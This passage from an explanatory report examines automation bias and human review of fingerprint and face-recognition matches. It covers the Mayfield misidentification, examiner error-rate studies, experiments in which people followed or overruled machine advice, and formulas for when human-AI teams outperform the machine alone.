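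Mayfield's print only partly resembled the latent print, and the examiners could have avoided the error. The Office of the Inspector General found that, after spotting as many as ten similar points, they began to reason backwards from Mayfield's clear print, "finding" its features in murky parts of the latent print. They also relied on tiny details such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, none of which corresponded to Daoud's print. They eventually believed that at least 15 points matched, so the 12-point minimum that many supporters of a fixed minimum propose would not have stopped them.

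The examiners also explained away differences between the two prints. Under the FBI's own rules, a single difference ruled out an identification unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it. The whole upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's finger. The examiners decided it came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, although the ridges lined up across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides. Each of their explanations for the other differences was plausible, but the identification depended on too many of them.

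The FBI then missed a chance to correct the mistake. On 13 April it learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the print with Mayfield's and reached a negative result. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". By then, its examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. They learned this only after identifying him, so it could not have caused the original error. But one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about its result if the person identified had been someone like "the Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that this knowledge contributed to the failure to reconsider, although overconfidence and the similarity of the prints mattered more.

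### Did the examiners trust the machine too much?

After the FBI wrongly identified Mayfield in the Madrid case, it asked an international panel of fingerprint experts what had gone wrong. Several panellists blamed overconfidence in the power of the automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The Office of the Inspector General disagreed. The examiners knew that many searches end without an identification, and the examiner who identified Mayfield had searched at least seven other prints from the case without identifying anyone. The AFIS had also returned a list of 20 candidates rather than a single name.

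These are good reasons to doubt that the examiners simply accepted the candidates AFIS returned. But someone who knows that most searches fail can still forget that a resemblance is weaker evidence when a search produced it. The Inspector General's advice is consistent with this explanation. The review called for particular care with AFIS candidates and recommended that the FBI re-examine past cases that rested on a single latent print found by a search.

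The agreement of later examiners was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The second FBI examiner knew that a colleague had already made an identification. The second examiner had retired and refused to be interviewed, so investigators could not establish how much that knowledge mattered. They found no compelling evidence that it had biased the result, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without pressure to agree with a colleague. But the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the FBI's conclusion.

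### Close non-matches in a proficiency test

In *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, Koehler and Liu (2020) tested how often very close non-matches fool examiners, which a single case cannot show. They put two such pairs in a compulsory online test that 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies each had five days to complete. In each pair, examiners saw eight minutiae that agreed, followed by one that did not.

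Examiners made false identifications in 17 of 107 answers (15.9 percent) for one pair of prints and 27 of 96 (28.1 percent) for the other, a combined error rate of 21.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 16.2 to 28.0 percent). Their written comments suggest that those who made the mistake had often failed to notice any important difference between the prints. A smaller number saw differences but dismissed them as unimportant, much as the FBI's examiners had done.

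The test probably produced more errors than the same prints would cause in many Western laboratories, because its instructions followed Chinese practice and discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive", which is often the sensible answer to a difficult pair. The test also used only two pairs, which the researchers had picked because the prints in each were so similar. The result shows how badly examiners can do when a search returns a very close non-match, but the test didn't measure how often that happens.

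### Error rates in the large FBI studies

Two larger studies used more ordinary pairs and found far fewer false identifications. The FBI ran both with Noblis, a US research company. In both studies, practising examiners knew they were being tested, and each judged about 100 pairs on a computer, one at a time. The researchers used AFIS searches to find similar prints from different people.

Ulery and colleagues published the first in 2011. They took their different-finger pairs from difficult comparisons in searches of an FBI gallery of more than 58 million people. The 169 examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of these pairs. False exclusions were much more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of same-finger pairs, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65 percent said they were not aware of having made a false exclusion since their training.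 Exclusions were seldom checked in casework, so most examiners had probably never had the chance to learn of these errors.

The second study tested whether a larger gallery and a better search system had made matters worse. For *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. They assigned each examiner 20 pairs of prints from the same finger and 80 pairs from different fingers. The examiners did not know these proportions and could not skip or reorder the pairs (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

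| Response | Same-finger pairs | Different-finger pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

These percentages include prints that examiners rejected as having no value, whereas the 2011 rates leave them out. When those prints are left out here too, the false identification rate is about 0.24 percent, compared with 0.15 percent in 2011, and the false exclusion rate is about 5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent. The apparent rise in false identifications means little, because one participant made more than half of them, and without that person the rate would have been below the 2011 figure. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the newer system had led to more false identifications. They suggest that precautions at some agencies may be working.

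One unusual participant in the eye-tracking study made six false identifications, four of them on pairs meant to be easy. When errors are this rare, the average error rate depends heavily on whether such a person takes part. The average is also a poor guide to the risk in a particular case, which may be close to zero with most examiners but much higher with one like this.

No two examiners made the same false identification in either FBI study. About 75 examiners saw each different-finger pair in the 2025 study, so these errors look like individual lapses that a second, independent examiner would usually catch. False exclusions were more often shared, and other examiners repeated 15 percent of them in 2025. But four examiners made the same false identification in the Mayfield case, and examiners made 44 false identifications on Koehler and Liu's two pairs. A second opinion seems to protect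 well against a lapse but much less against a very close non-match, especially if the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion.

Even a rate of 0.2 percent can matter when an examiner works through whole lists. In the 2025 study, where one pair in five came from the same finger, about 1.3 percent of all identifications were wrong. In the earlier example of 100 searches with 15 candidates each, only 20 of the 1,500 candidates are true matches. At the study's rates, an examiner who compared them all would make about 12.5 correct identifications and three false ones, so roughly one identification in five would be wrong. That share is almost certainly too high, because many lower-ranked candidates are easier to exclude than the prints in the study, and verification would catch some mistakes.

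### How low error rates and rank effects fit together

The results of the FBI studies and the casework experiment by Dror and colleagues don't conflict, because they measured different things. In the FBI studies, examiners saw each pair of prints on its own, so the results show how well they compare prints without a ranking to influence them. Dror and colleagues measured how examiners' comparisons change with a print's place on a list.

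The average error rate can also be low even when rank has a large effect. If examiners falsely identified 0.4 percent of wrong candidates ranked first and 0.05 percent of those ranked lower, they would be eight times as likely to falsely identify the first candidate as any other. But the average across a list of 15 wrong candidates would be only 0.07 percent, lower than in either FBI study.

A low overall error rate can likewise mask a high error rate on very close non-matches. If 1 in 100 pairs of prints from different fingers were as deceptive as those in the Chinese test, and examiners falsely identified 21.7 percent of these deceptive pairs, the overall error rate would be only about 0.2 percent if they made no mistakes on the rest.

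People may also work differently when they know they are being tested. Ulery and colleagues asked participants to be as careful as they would be in casework and gave them several weeks to finish. Many were volunteers, and all had to answer for every pair. In casework, an examiner with a long candidate list and other cases waiting can stop after finding a convincing match, or skim the last ten entries. The tests are therefore unlikely to show the habit that Dror and colleagues found. But casework is safer than the tests in some ways, because examiners can consult colleagues, look at other prints from the same person, and have their identifications verified.

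None of these studies measured how many false identifications laboratories report to the police. The FBI studies left out the candidate list and the later checks. Dror and colleagues included the list, but they changed its order and studied individual examiners' decisions.

Blind proficiency tests come closer to ordinary casework. A laboratory mixes prints from a known source into its usual workload, so examiners do not know which cases are tests. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) describes Gardner and colleagues' study of such a programme in one crime laboratory. They used software to score the quality of each test print from 0 to 100, then compared examiners' results on good and bad prints. If a laboratory also recorded where the true match appeared on each candidate list, it could measure how much its examiners rely on rank when the lists are in the order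 the AFIS actually produces.

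## How automated advice changes a human comparison

A fingerprint's rank on a candidate list is a mild form of advice. Many systems give more direct advice. A passport gate may show its operator the word "match" beside two faces, and a face search may show a score of 98 beside a candidate. To measure the effect of such advice, researchers usually give people some deliberately wrong advice and count how often they follow it. They did this first with flight simulators and later with faces.

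### Wrong instructions in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes it in detail. Eighty students each operated a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

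The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

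Skitka calls these two failures omission errors and commission errors. An analyst who accepts a wrong match from a face search makes a commission error. An analyst may be making an omission error if they assume that the culprit has no custody photograph because the search did not return one.

The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so also having perfect instruments to check added almost nothing.

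The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. How much people rely on an aid can therefore differ greatly from how much they say they trust it. However, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

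Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

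In a second student experiment, Skitka tried several ways to reduce the errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling people during training that they must verify. Only explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped. It cut the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

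### Attention or a lower standard

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and proposed that attention was a large part of the explanation. They linked automation bias to complacency, in which operators check an automated system too little because other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. On this account, people who receive advice pay less attention to evidence that could contradict it. They may not look at that evidence at all, or may look without taking it in.

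Alternatively, people may examine the evidence properly but give the advice too much weight. In face comparison, signal detection theory can help separate these explanations. If the word "match" draws attention away from the faces, sensitivity (d′) should fall. If reviewers still look carefully but overweight the advice, only response bias (c) should fall.

### Pathologists who abandoned correct answers

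The cockpit experiments are old, and their aids were simple alarms. Recent evidence from medicine shows that experts who interpret medical images also follow wrong advice from modern AI systems, though much less often than Skitka's students did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

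Experts estimated the share of tumour cells, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI advice (about 7 percent), an expert who had been right without the advice switched to the AI system's wrong answer. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. By this measure the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, but the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with it.

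The 7 percent figure is a share of all judgements made with advice, including those where the advice was right, so the over-reliance rate as defined earlier would be higher. On the other hand, no group judged the images twice without advice. Some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and a few of those changes would have matched the AI system's advice by chance.

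For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They abandoned correct answers no more often under this limit, but when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. The time limit also moved their estimates closer to the AI system's in general. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports a similar effect with faces. Pathology experts with more years of experience relied on the advice less.

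### Labels beside pairs of faces

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments modelled on the work of passport-gate operators. In each experiment, thirty students each judged 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of the same person and 15 of two different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 percent of the labels were right, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were "unresolved".

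In the first experiment, the researchers told students that some labels were wrong and that they should ignore every label. In the second, they told students to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often students answered "same", with d′ and c calculated from the published group averages.

| Instruction | Label | "Same" answers to same-person pairs | "Same" answers to different-person pairs | d′ | c |
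|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels | "Same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| Ignore labels | "Unresolved" | 76% | 37% | 1.04 | −0.19 |
| Ignore labels | "Different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Check labels | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Check labels | "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| Check labels | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Even students who tried to ignore the labels tended to agree with them. Among students who were checking the labels, a wrong "same" label raised false acceptances from 31 percent to 52 percent. Sensitivity changed little and in no consistent direction, while response bias shifted towards the label's answer. The exact numbers are uncertain because each student saw only three different-person pairs with a wrong "same" label, giving 90 such judgements per experiment.

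The third experiment tested how people respond to wrong labels after they have come to trust a system. No label was wrong in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 the students were told after each answer whether they had been right. Wrong labels then appeared among the last 70 pairs. Compared with correct labels, they lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for same-person pairs and by 39 points for different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is very imprecise because each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair. But students made significantly more errors on wrongly labelled pairs than in the first experiment, which supports the idea that a system's rare mistakes are harder to catch when it has a good record.

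The labels may not explain all of these errors. Accuracy on different-person pairs marked "unresolved" also fell as low as 40 percent in the third experiment. Since 93 percent of the pairs showed the same person, and feedback made this obvious, the students had probably learned to expect "same" regardless of the label. Impostors are even rarer at real passport gates, so operators there have more reason to expect a match.

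### Advice from a person or a computer

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students might have been attending to the labels instead of the faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested that explanation with 376 volunteers. Each volunteer had unlimited time to compare 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, half of which showed the same person. One group saw no labels. The researchers told a second group that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third that a person had. In these two groups, each pair carried the label "same person" for half the volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time. The volunteers did not know this.

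After excluding 33 people who misjudged photographs of well-known celebrities, Howard and colleagues obtained these results:

| Label | "Same" answers to same-person pairs | "Same" answers to different-person pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Response bias differed clearly between the two labels. Near the middle of the seven-point scale, the difference was about one step, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person". The evidence that the labels reduced attention to the faces is much weaker. Sensitivity was somewhat lower with "same person" labels, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and a second measure of sensitivity, which used the whole scale, hardly varied between conditions. Howard and colleagues concluded from the overlap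 that the labels did not reduce attention, which is a little too strong because overlapping intervals cannot rule out a small loss.

Volunteers gave almost the same weight to a person's decision as to a computer's. When the researchers asked separate groups about trust, 18 percent said they did not trust other people to identify someone, and 8 percent said the same of computers. This did not change how much the labels swayed them. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has declared a match may therefore be no more independent than one who has seen the software's answer.

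A "same person" label raised false acceptances by 6 percentage points over the group without labels, a smaller effect than in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, where it raised them by 21 points over the "unresolved" pairs. One likely reason for the difference is that Fysh and Bindemann told students, correctly, that most of the labels were right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) used the actual answers of a highly accurate algorithm and also found that a plain yes-or-no verdict made people more likely to answer "match".

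These results are compatible with the attention account, which Parasuraman and Manzey developed mainly for people doing several tasks at once. The volunteers had little to do but compare one pair of faces. An analyst working through a long candidate list with other cases waiting may well also look less carefully. But the face experiments show that looking carefully is not enough, because people who can still see the differences between two faces may accept them as a match once a machine has proposed it.

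### When the faces are hard to compare

People should rely more on good advice when a comparison is difficult, but the difficulty also makes it harder to tell whether the advice is good. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, studied this with 320 people recruited online. Each person judged 30 pairs of faces from either a normal set or a harder one. They answered first, then saw the machine's suggestion and similarity score, and could change their answer. The researchers altered the output of a real face recognition system so that it was right for 95 percent, 50 percent or 5 percent of the pairs.

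| Pairs | Machine's accuracy | First answers correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Normal | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Hard | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

To compare good and bad advice fairly, it helps to measure the effect of each as a share of the answers it could have changed. On the normal pairs, people who saw the accurate machine's suggestions were initially wrong 29 percent of the time, and the advice removed about a third of those errors. People who saw the inaccurate machine's suggestions lost only about one in 20 of their correct answers. The pattern reversed on the hard pairs, where good advice removed about a sixth of the errors and people given bad advice lost three in ten of their correct answers.

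People could not tell that this was happening. In a final survey, those who had judged normal pairs rated the more accurate machines as more useful. Those who had judged hard pairs rated the machines about equally, even though one was almost always right and another almost always wrong. This fits the results with shrunken police photographs in *Peepers & Pixels*, where people stayed confident after their accuracy had fallen to chance. A reviewer with a poor surveillance image is likely to have lost most of their ability to check the software and to be largely unaware of the loss.

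Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested machines whose accuracy changed, including one that fell from 95 percent to 50 percent and then to 5 percent. At each change, they told some people that a different machine was now giving the suggestions, but not whether it was better or worse. On the normal pairs, following this machine's advice lowered these people's accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with 4 points for people who received no notice. If the result holds up, a police force that updates its face recognition software should tell its reviewers, so that they do not carry over their trust in the old version.

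Only 20 people took part in each condition, and their scores varied widely, so small differences such as this one may be due to chance. A machine that is wrong 95 percent of the time is also unrealistic as a product, although a face search with no minimum similarity score can easily be wrong about 95 percent of the faces it returns. The researchers reported only overall accuracy, and 24 of the 30 pairs in each set showed the same person, so the published results do not show whether sensitivity or response bias changed.

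### Similarity scores and criminal records

Candidate lists often show other information alongside a face and a score, which may include the person's criminal record. A criminal record can cause *contextual bias*, where information about the case influences a comparison it should not affect. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of scores and criminal records in an online experiment with 149 members of the US public.

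Each participant completed two simulated face searches. In each, they compared a real surveillance image of a suspect with photographs of three similar-looking men, rated from 1 to 7 how much each man looked like the suspect, and then picked one as the culprit or answered "none of them". The suspect was never among the three men, so every pick was a mistake.

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three men "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the man with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, with an average rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for the man with 90 and 3.20 for the man with 84. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom people picked. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5 percent chose the man with 98, 31.8 percent the man with 90 and 33.6 percent the man with 84.

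In the other search, the researchers replaced the scores with random facts about the men. One had previous convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. This time the information changed people's choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2 percent chose the man with the convictions, 26.2 percent the man who had been in prison and 22.6 percent the man from the Coast Guard. The effect on perceived similarity was weaker, with average ratings of 3.53 for the man with convictions, 3.22 for the man who had been in prison and 3.14 for the man from the Coast Guard.

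The experiment cannot show that a criminal record biases reviewers but a score does not, because the men in the search with scores were all White and those in the search with biographical details were all Black. Most participants were White, and the extra difficulty of comparing faces from another ethnic group may have made them more open to influence. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that race could explain the different results. They also suggest that a story about a person may be more persuasive than a number.

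The experiment had other weaknesses. Even the lowest score, 84 out of 100, may have looked like a strong match, so people had little reason to rule that man out. Only 110 people made a choice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The men always appeared in the same order, with scores of 98, 90 and then 84, so position may explain some of the difference in similarity ratings. Few people seem to have paid close attention, since only 14 percent made fewer than two errors on a final test of six statements about the candidates.

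Inattention may also explain why 22 people picked a man who was in prison when the crime was committed. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates. If so, they treated his imprisonment as a sign of guilt without realizing that it ruled him out.

Because no list contained the culprit, the experiment measured only false identifications. It cannot show whether a high score would have helped people pick the right man, or whether a criminal record attached to someone else would have made them less likely to pick him.

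### Why a relevant fact can still spoil a comparison

Some forensic examiners defend using case information, arguing that it can make their decisions more accurate. A man with several convictions for phone theft may indeed be more likely to have stolen a phone than someone with none. Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner who reaches the right answer this way does so for the wrong reason, and that others will then give the comparison more weight than it deserves.

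Suppose a candidate's record doubles the odds that he is the thief, and the likeness between the two faces, judged on its own, triples them. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by six. Now suppose the examiner lets the record influence the comparison and reports a match that seems strong enough to multiply the odds by six on its own. A detective who then adds the record will multiply the odds by 12, because the record has been counted twice. The detective needs to know about the record at some point, but the examiner can compare the faces without it.

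The same influence can affect fingerprint examiners. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 study by Dror and Charlton in which examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, then looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements. The effect was stronger with difficult prints, just as wrong advice did more damage with difficult faces.

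### From volunteers to trained examiners

Nearly everyone in the face experiments was a student or a member of the public. Many police users have no training either, which makes this less of a limitation. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit that found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches. Experience alone may not help these users much, because they seldom learn whether their decisions were right.

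The best trained examiners are much better than the public at comparing faces, and examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. These differences should protect them, but greater skill does not necessarily make someone less biased. In a study of crime scene investigators by van den Eeden and colleagues, which Stewart and Kukucka describe, misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as it did students. The influence of rank on fingerprint examiners also suggests that skill does not always prevent bias, although the pathology experiment suggests that experience can reduce reliance on advice.

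Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how advice would affect a skilled, cautious examiner if it moved the examiner's cut-off as far as it moved a student's. A hypothetical examiner with a d′ of 3 and a c of 0.5 would wrongly accept about 2.3 percent of different-person pairs without advice. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the label "same" lowered c by 0.47 compared with "unresolved". The same change would raise the examiner's false acceptances to about 6.3 percent, which is far below the students' 52 percent but nearly three times the examiner's rate without advice.

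The software might sway real examiners less than this because they know how it fails, or more because they have often seen it succeed. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) found that novices trusted a face recognition system more after using it, and suggested that professionals who use one regularly may trust it even more. People who did well with its help also tended to be good at comparing faces without it. Neither Fysh and Bindemann nor Howard and colleagues measured this ability, as *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) points out, so their averages may combine people who resisted wrong labels with others who followed nearly all of them.

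An agency could measure how the software's advice affects its own examiners by testing them on pairs of faces that it knows do or don't match, including some that the software wrongly matched. For each pair, half the examiners would see the software's answer and half would see only the faces. Comparing the two groups would show how many false matches the advice led examiners to accept and how many more true matches they would miss without it.

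## When operators overrule a machine that is right

People who accept a machine's wrong answers may also reject its correct ones. This under-reliance is easy to overlook in police work because nobody is wrongly arrested when a reviewer dismisses a correct match. But in experiments with an accurate face recognition system, under-reliance caused most of the human-machine team's mistakes.

### Less accurate than the machine alone

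*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with members of the UK public. Each person judged 84 pairs of photographs unaided and then another 84, half of which showed the same person. During the second set, some people saw a line such as "Computer says: same" with each pair, while a control group saw only a message that the computer was offline. Carragher and Hancock told people to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

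The computer's answers came from a real neural network, which had judged all 168 pairs correctly. The researchers reversed some of its answers, usually on the pairs closest to its threshold, to create mistakes for people to catch. The table shows the results for the accurate versions of the machine.

| Version of the machine | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
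| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| People told its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| People not told its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group that used the machine became more accurate, while the control groups' accuracy hardly changed. But the groups that used the machine would have done even better by copying its answers. Showing the similarity score made no statistically detectable difference, and neither did telling people how accurate the machine was.

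In the first experiment, the machine was right about 82 of the 84 pairs, and people gave the right answer for about 70. They overruled about 12 of the machine's right answers if they accepted both of its mistakes, and about 14 if they caught both. Their under-reliance rate was between 14.5 and 17 percent, although they knew that the machine was almost always right. People tended to answer "different" throughout, so most of the right answers they overruled were probably matches.

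They also let the machine's mistakes through. A wrong answer from the machine lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on same-person pairs and 15 points on different-person pairs, although these figures come from only four pairs of photographs. In the final experiment, one version of the machine made mistakes only on pairs that about 90 percent or more of people judge correctly on their own. Accuracy on those pairs fell, and people working with the machine again did worse than the machine alone, although Carragher and Hancock had expected them to correct these obvious errors and outperform it.

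In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) compared the same results with statistical models of how people might combine their own judgement with a machine's. They called the teamwork "highly inefficient" and found that it most resembled the least efficient models they tested.

Carragher and Hancock were encouraged that a machine that was right only 54.8 percent of the time did not make people less accurate, even when they did not know how poor it was. They suggest that people can gauge a machine's accuracy to some degree. But accuracy would have stayed almost the same even if people had followed the poor machine as readily as the good one. If their accuracy had risen by 8 points when the machine was right and fallen by 8 when it was wrong, the overall gain would have been less than 1 point. The overall score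 therefore cannot show whether people discounted the poor machine's advice.

### How much overruling a team can afford

A simple formula shows why a few unnecessary corrections can outweigh the mistakes a reviewer catches. Let *a* be the probability that the machine is right, *u* the share of its right answers that the operator overrules, and *o* the share of its wrong answers that the operator accepts. If the only possible answers are "same" and "different", overruling a wrong answer always produces the right one, so:

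team accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

The operator and machine together reach the right answer when the operator accepts a right answer from the machine or corrects a wrong one. Suppose the machine is right 98 percent of the time, and the operator overrules 5 percent of its right answers and accepts half of its wrong ones. In 1,000 comparisons, the machine makes 20 mistakes. The operator corrects 10 of them but overrules 49 of the 980 right answers. Together they are right 941 times, or 94.1 percent, compared with 98 percent for the machine alone.

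Subtracting the machine's accuracy from the team's shows that review helps only if:

(1 − a)(1 − o) > au

In this example, review improves the results only if the operator overrules fewer than 10 right answers, or about 1 percent of them. Even if the operator caught every mistake, the limit would be only about 2 percent. If the machine were right 99.9 percent of the time and the operator still caught half of its mistakes, the limit would be about one right answer in 2,000. Better software therefore makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the results, unless the reviewer also becomes more selective about when to overrule it.

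The value of *a* has to come from the cases the operator sees, where the software can be far less accurate than in a test. In the earlier example of a search through one million entries, accepting every candidate would give the right answer only 31 percent of the time, whereas the reviewer's own judgment would be right about 75 percent of the time. Reviewers have even more reason to reject most candidates when the software lists them without applying a threshold. The experiments with accurate machines are closer to the work of a passport-gate operator who sees a verdict on each traveller.

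### When a false accusation costs more than a miss

The formula counts all errors alike, but a police force may consider a false accusation much worse than a missed culprit. Suppose a reviewer sees only the matches that a machine proposes, so overruling a right answer loses a culprit and overruling a wrong one protects an innocent person. If a false accusation does *k* times as much harm as a miss, review reduces the total harm when:

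k(1 − a)(1 − o) > au

With the same figures as before, the reviewer clears 10 innocent people but also 49 culprits in every 1,000 proposals. Review is therefore worthwhile if a false accusation does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a miss. Many people would accept that trade because, although the team is less accurate than the machine, its mistakes do less harm.

Overruling the machine can also put an innocent person at risk. When the machine correctly reports that two photographs show different people, an operator who overrules it creates a false identification. A detective who already has a suspect, for example, might dismiss a correct non-match as a software fault. An agency therefore needs to measure separately how often its staff overrule correct "same" answers and correct "different" answers.

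### When human–AI teams beat both partners

The same problem arises in medicine. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derived a general condition for a human-machine team to be more accurate than either member alone. If the machine is the more accurate member, and the team keeps any answer on which person and machine agree, the person must be right more often than wrong when overruling the machine. The operator in the example above falls far short of this, because only 10 of the 59 corrections are right.

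They checked the condition against seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI system's answers, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI system. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and clinicians who kept their own answers against its advice were wrong more often than right.

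One of those four studies asked 12 radiologists to judge 120 knee scans. When they overruled the AI system, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 80 percent for the system alone. In another study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel. Their accuracy was 77 percent without the AI tool, and the tool's own accuracy was 73 percent. With the tool's help, the endoscopists reached 80 percent, and they were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases in which they overruled it.

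A larger body of research shows the same pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both partners when the person was the better one (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54).

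In one of the experiments, an AI system was right 73 percent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People working alone judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly. With the system's help they reached 69 percent, still below the system's own accuracy. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

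More recent AI systems have not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included how the AI performed alone. The experiments varied widely and did not test face or fingerprint software, so the average is a poor guide to any particular police system. But teams usually do worse than the machine when the machine is more accurate than the person, and good face-matching software is much more accurate than most people when the photographs are clear.

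### Confidence that does not track skill

Most people do not know exactly how good they are at matching faces, so they cannot use that knowledge to work out when to defer to the machine. In a 2024 follow-up to the face-matching experiments, 160 people in the United States judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a simulated system that was right 95 percent of the time. Their confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to their accuracy.

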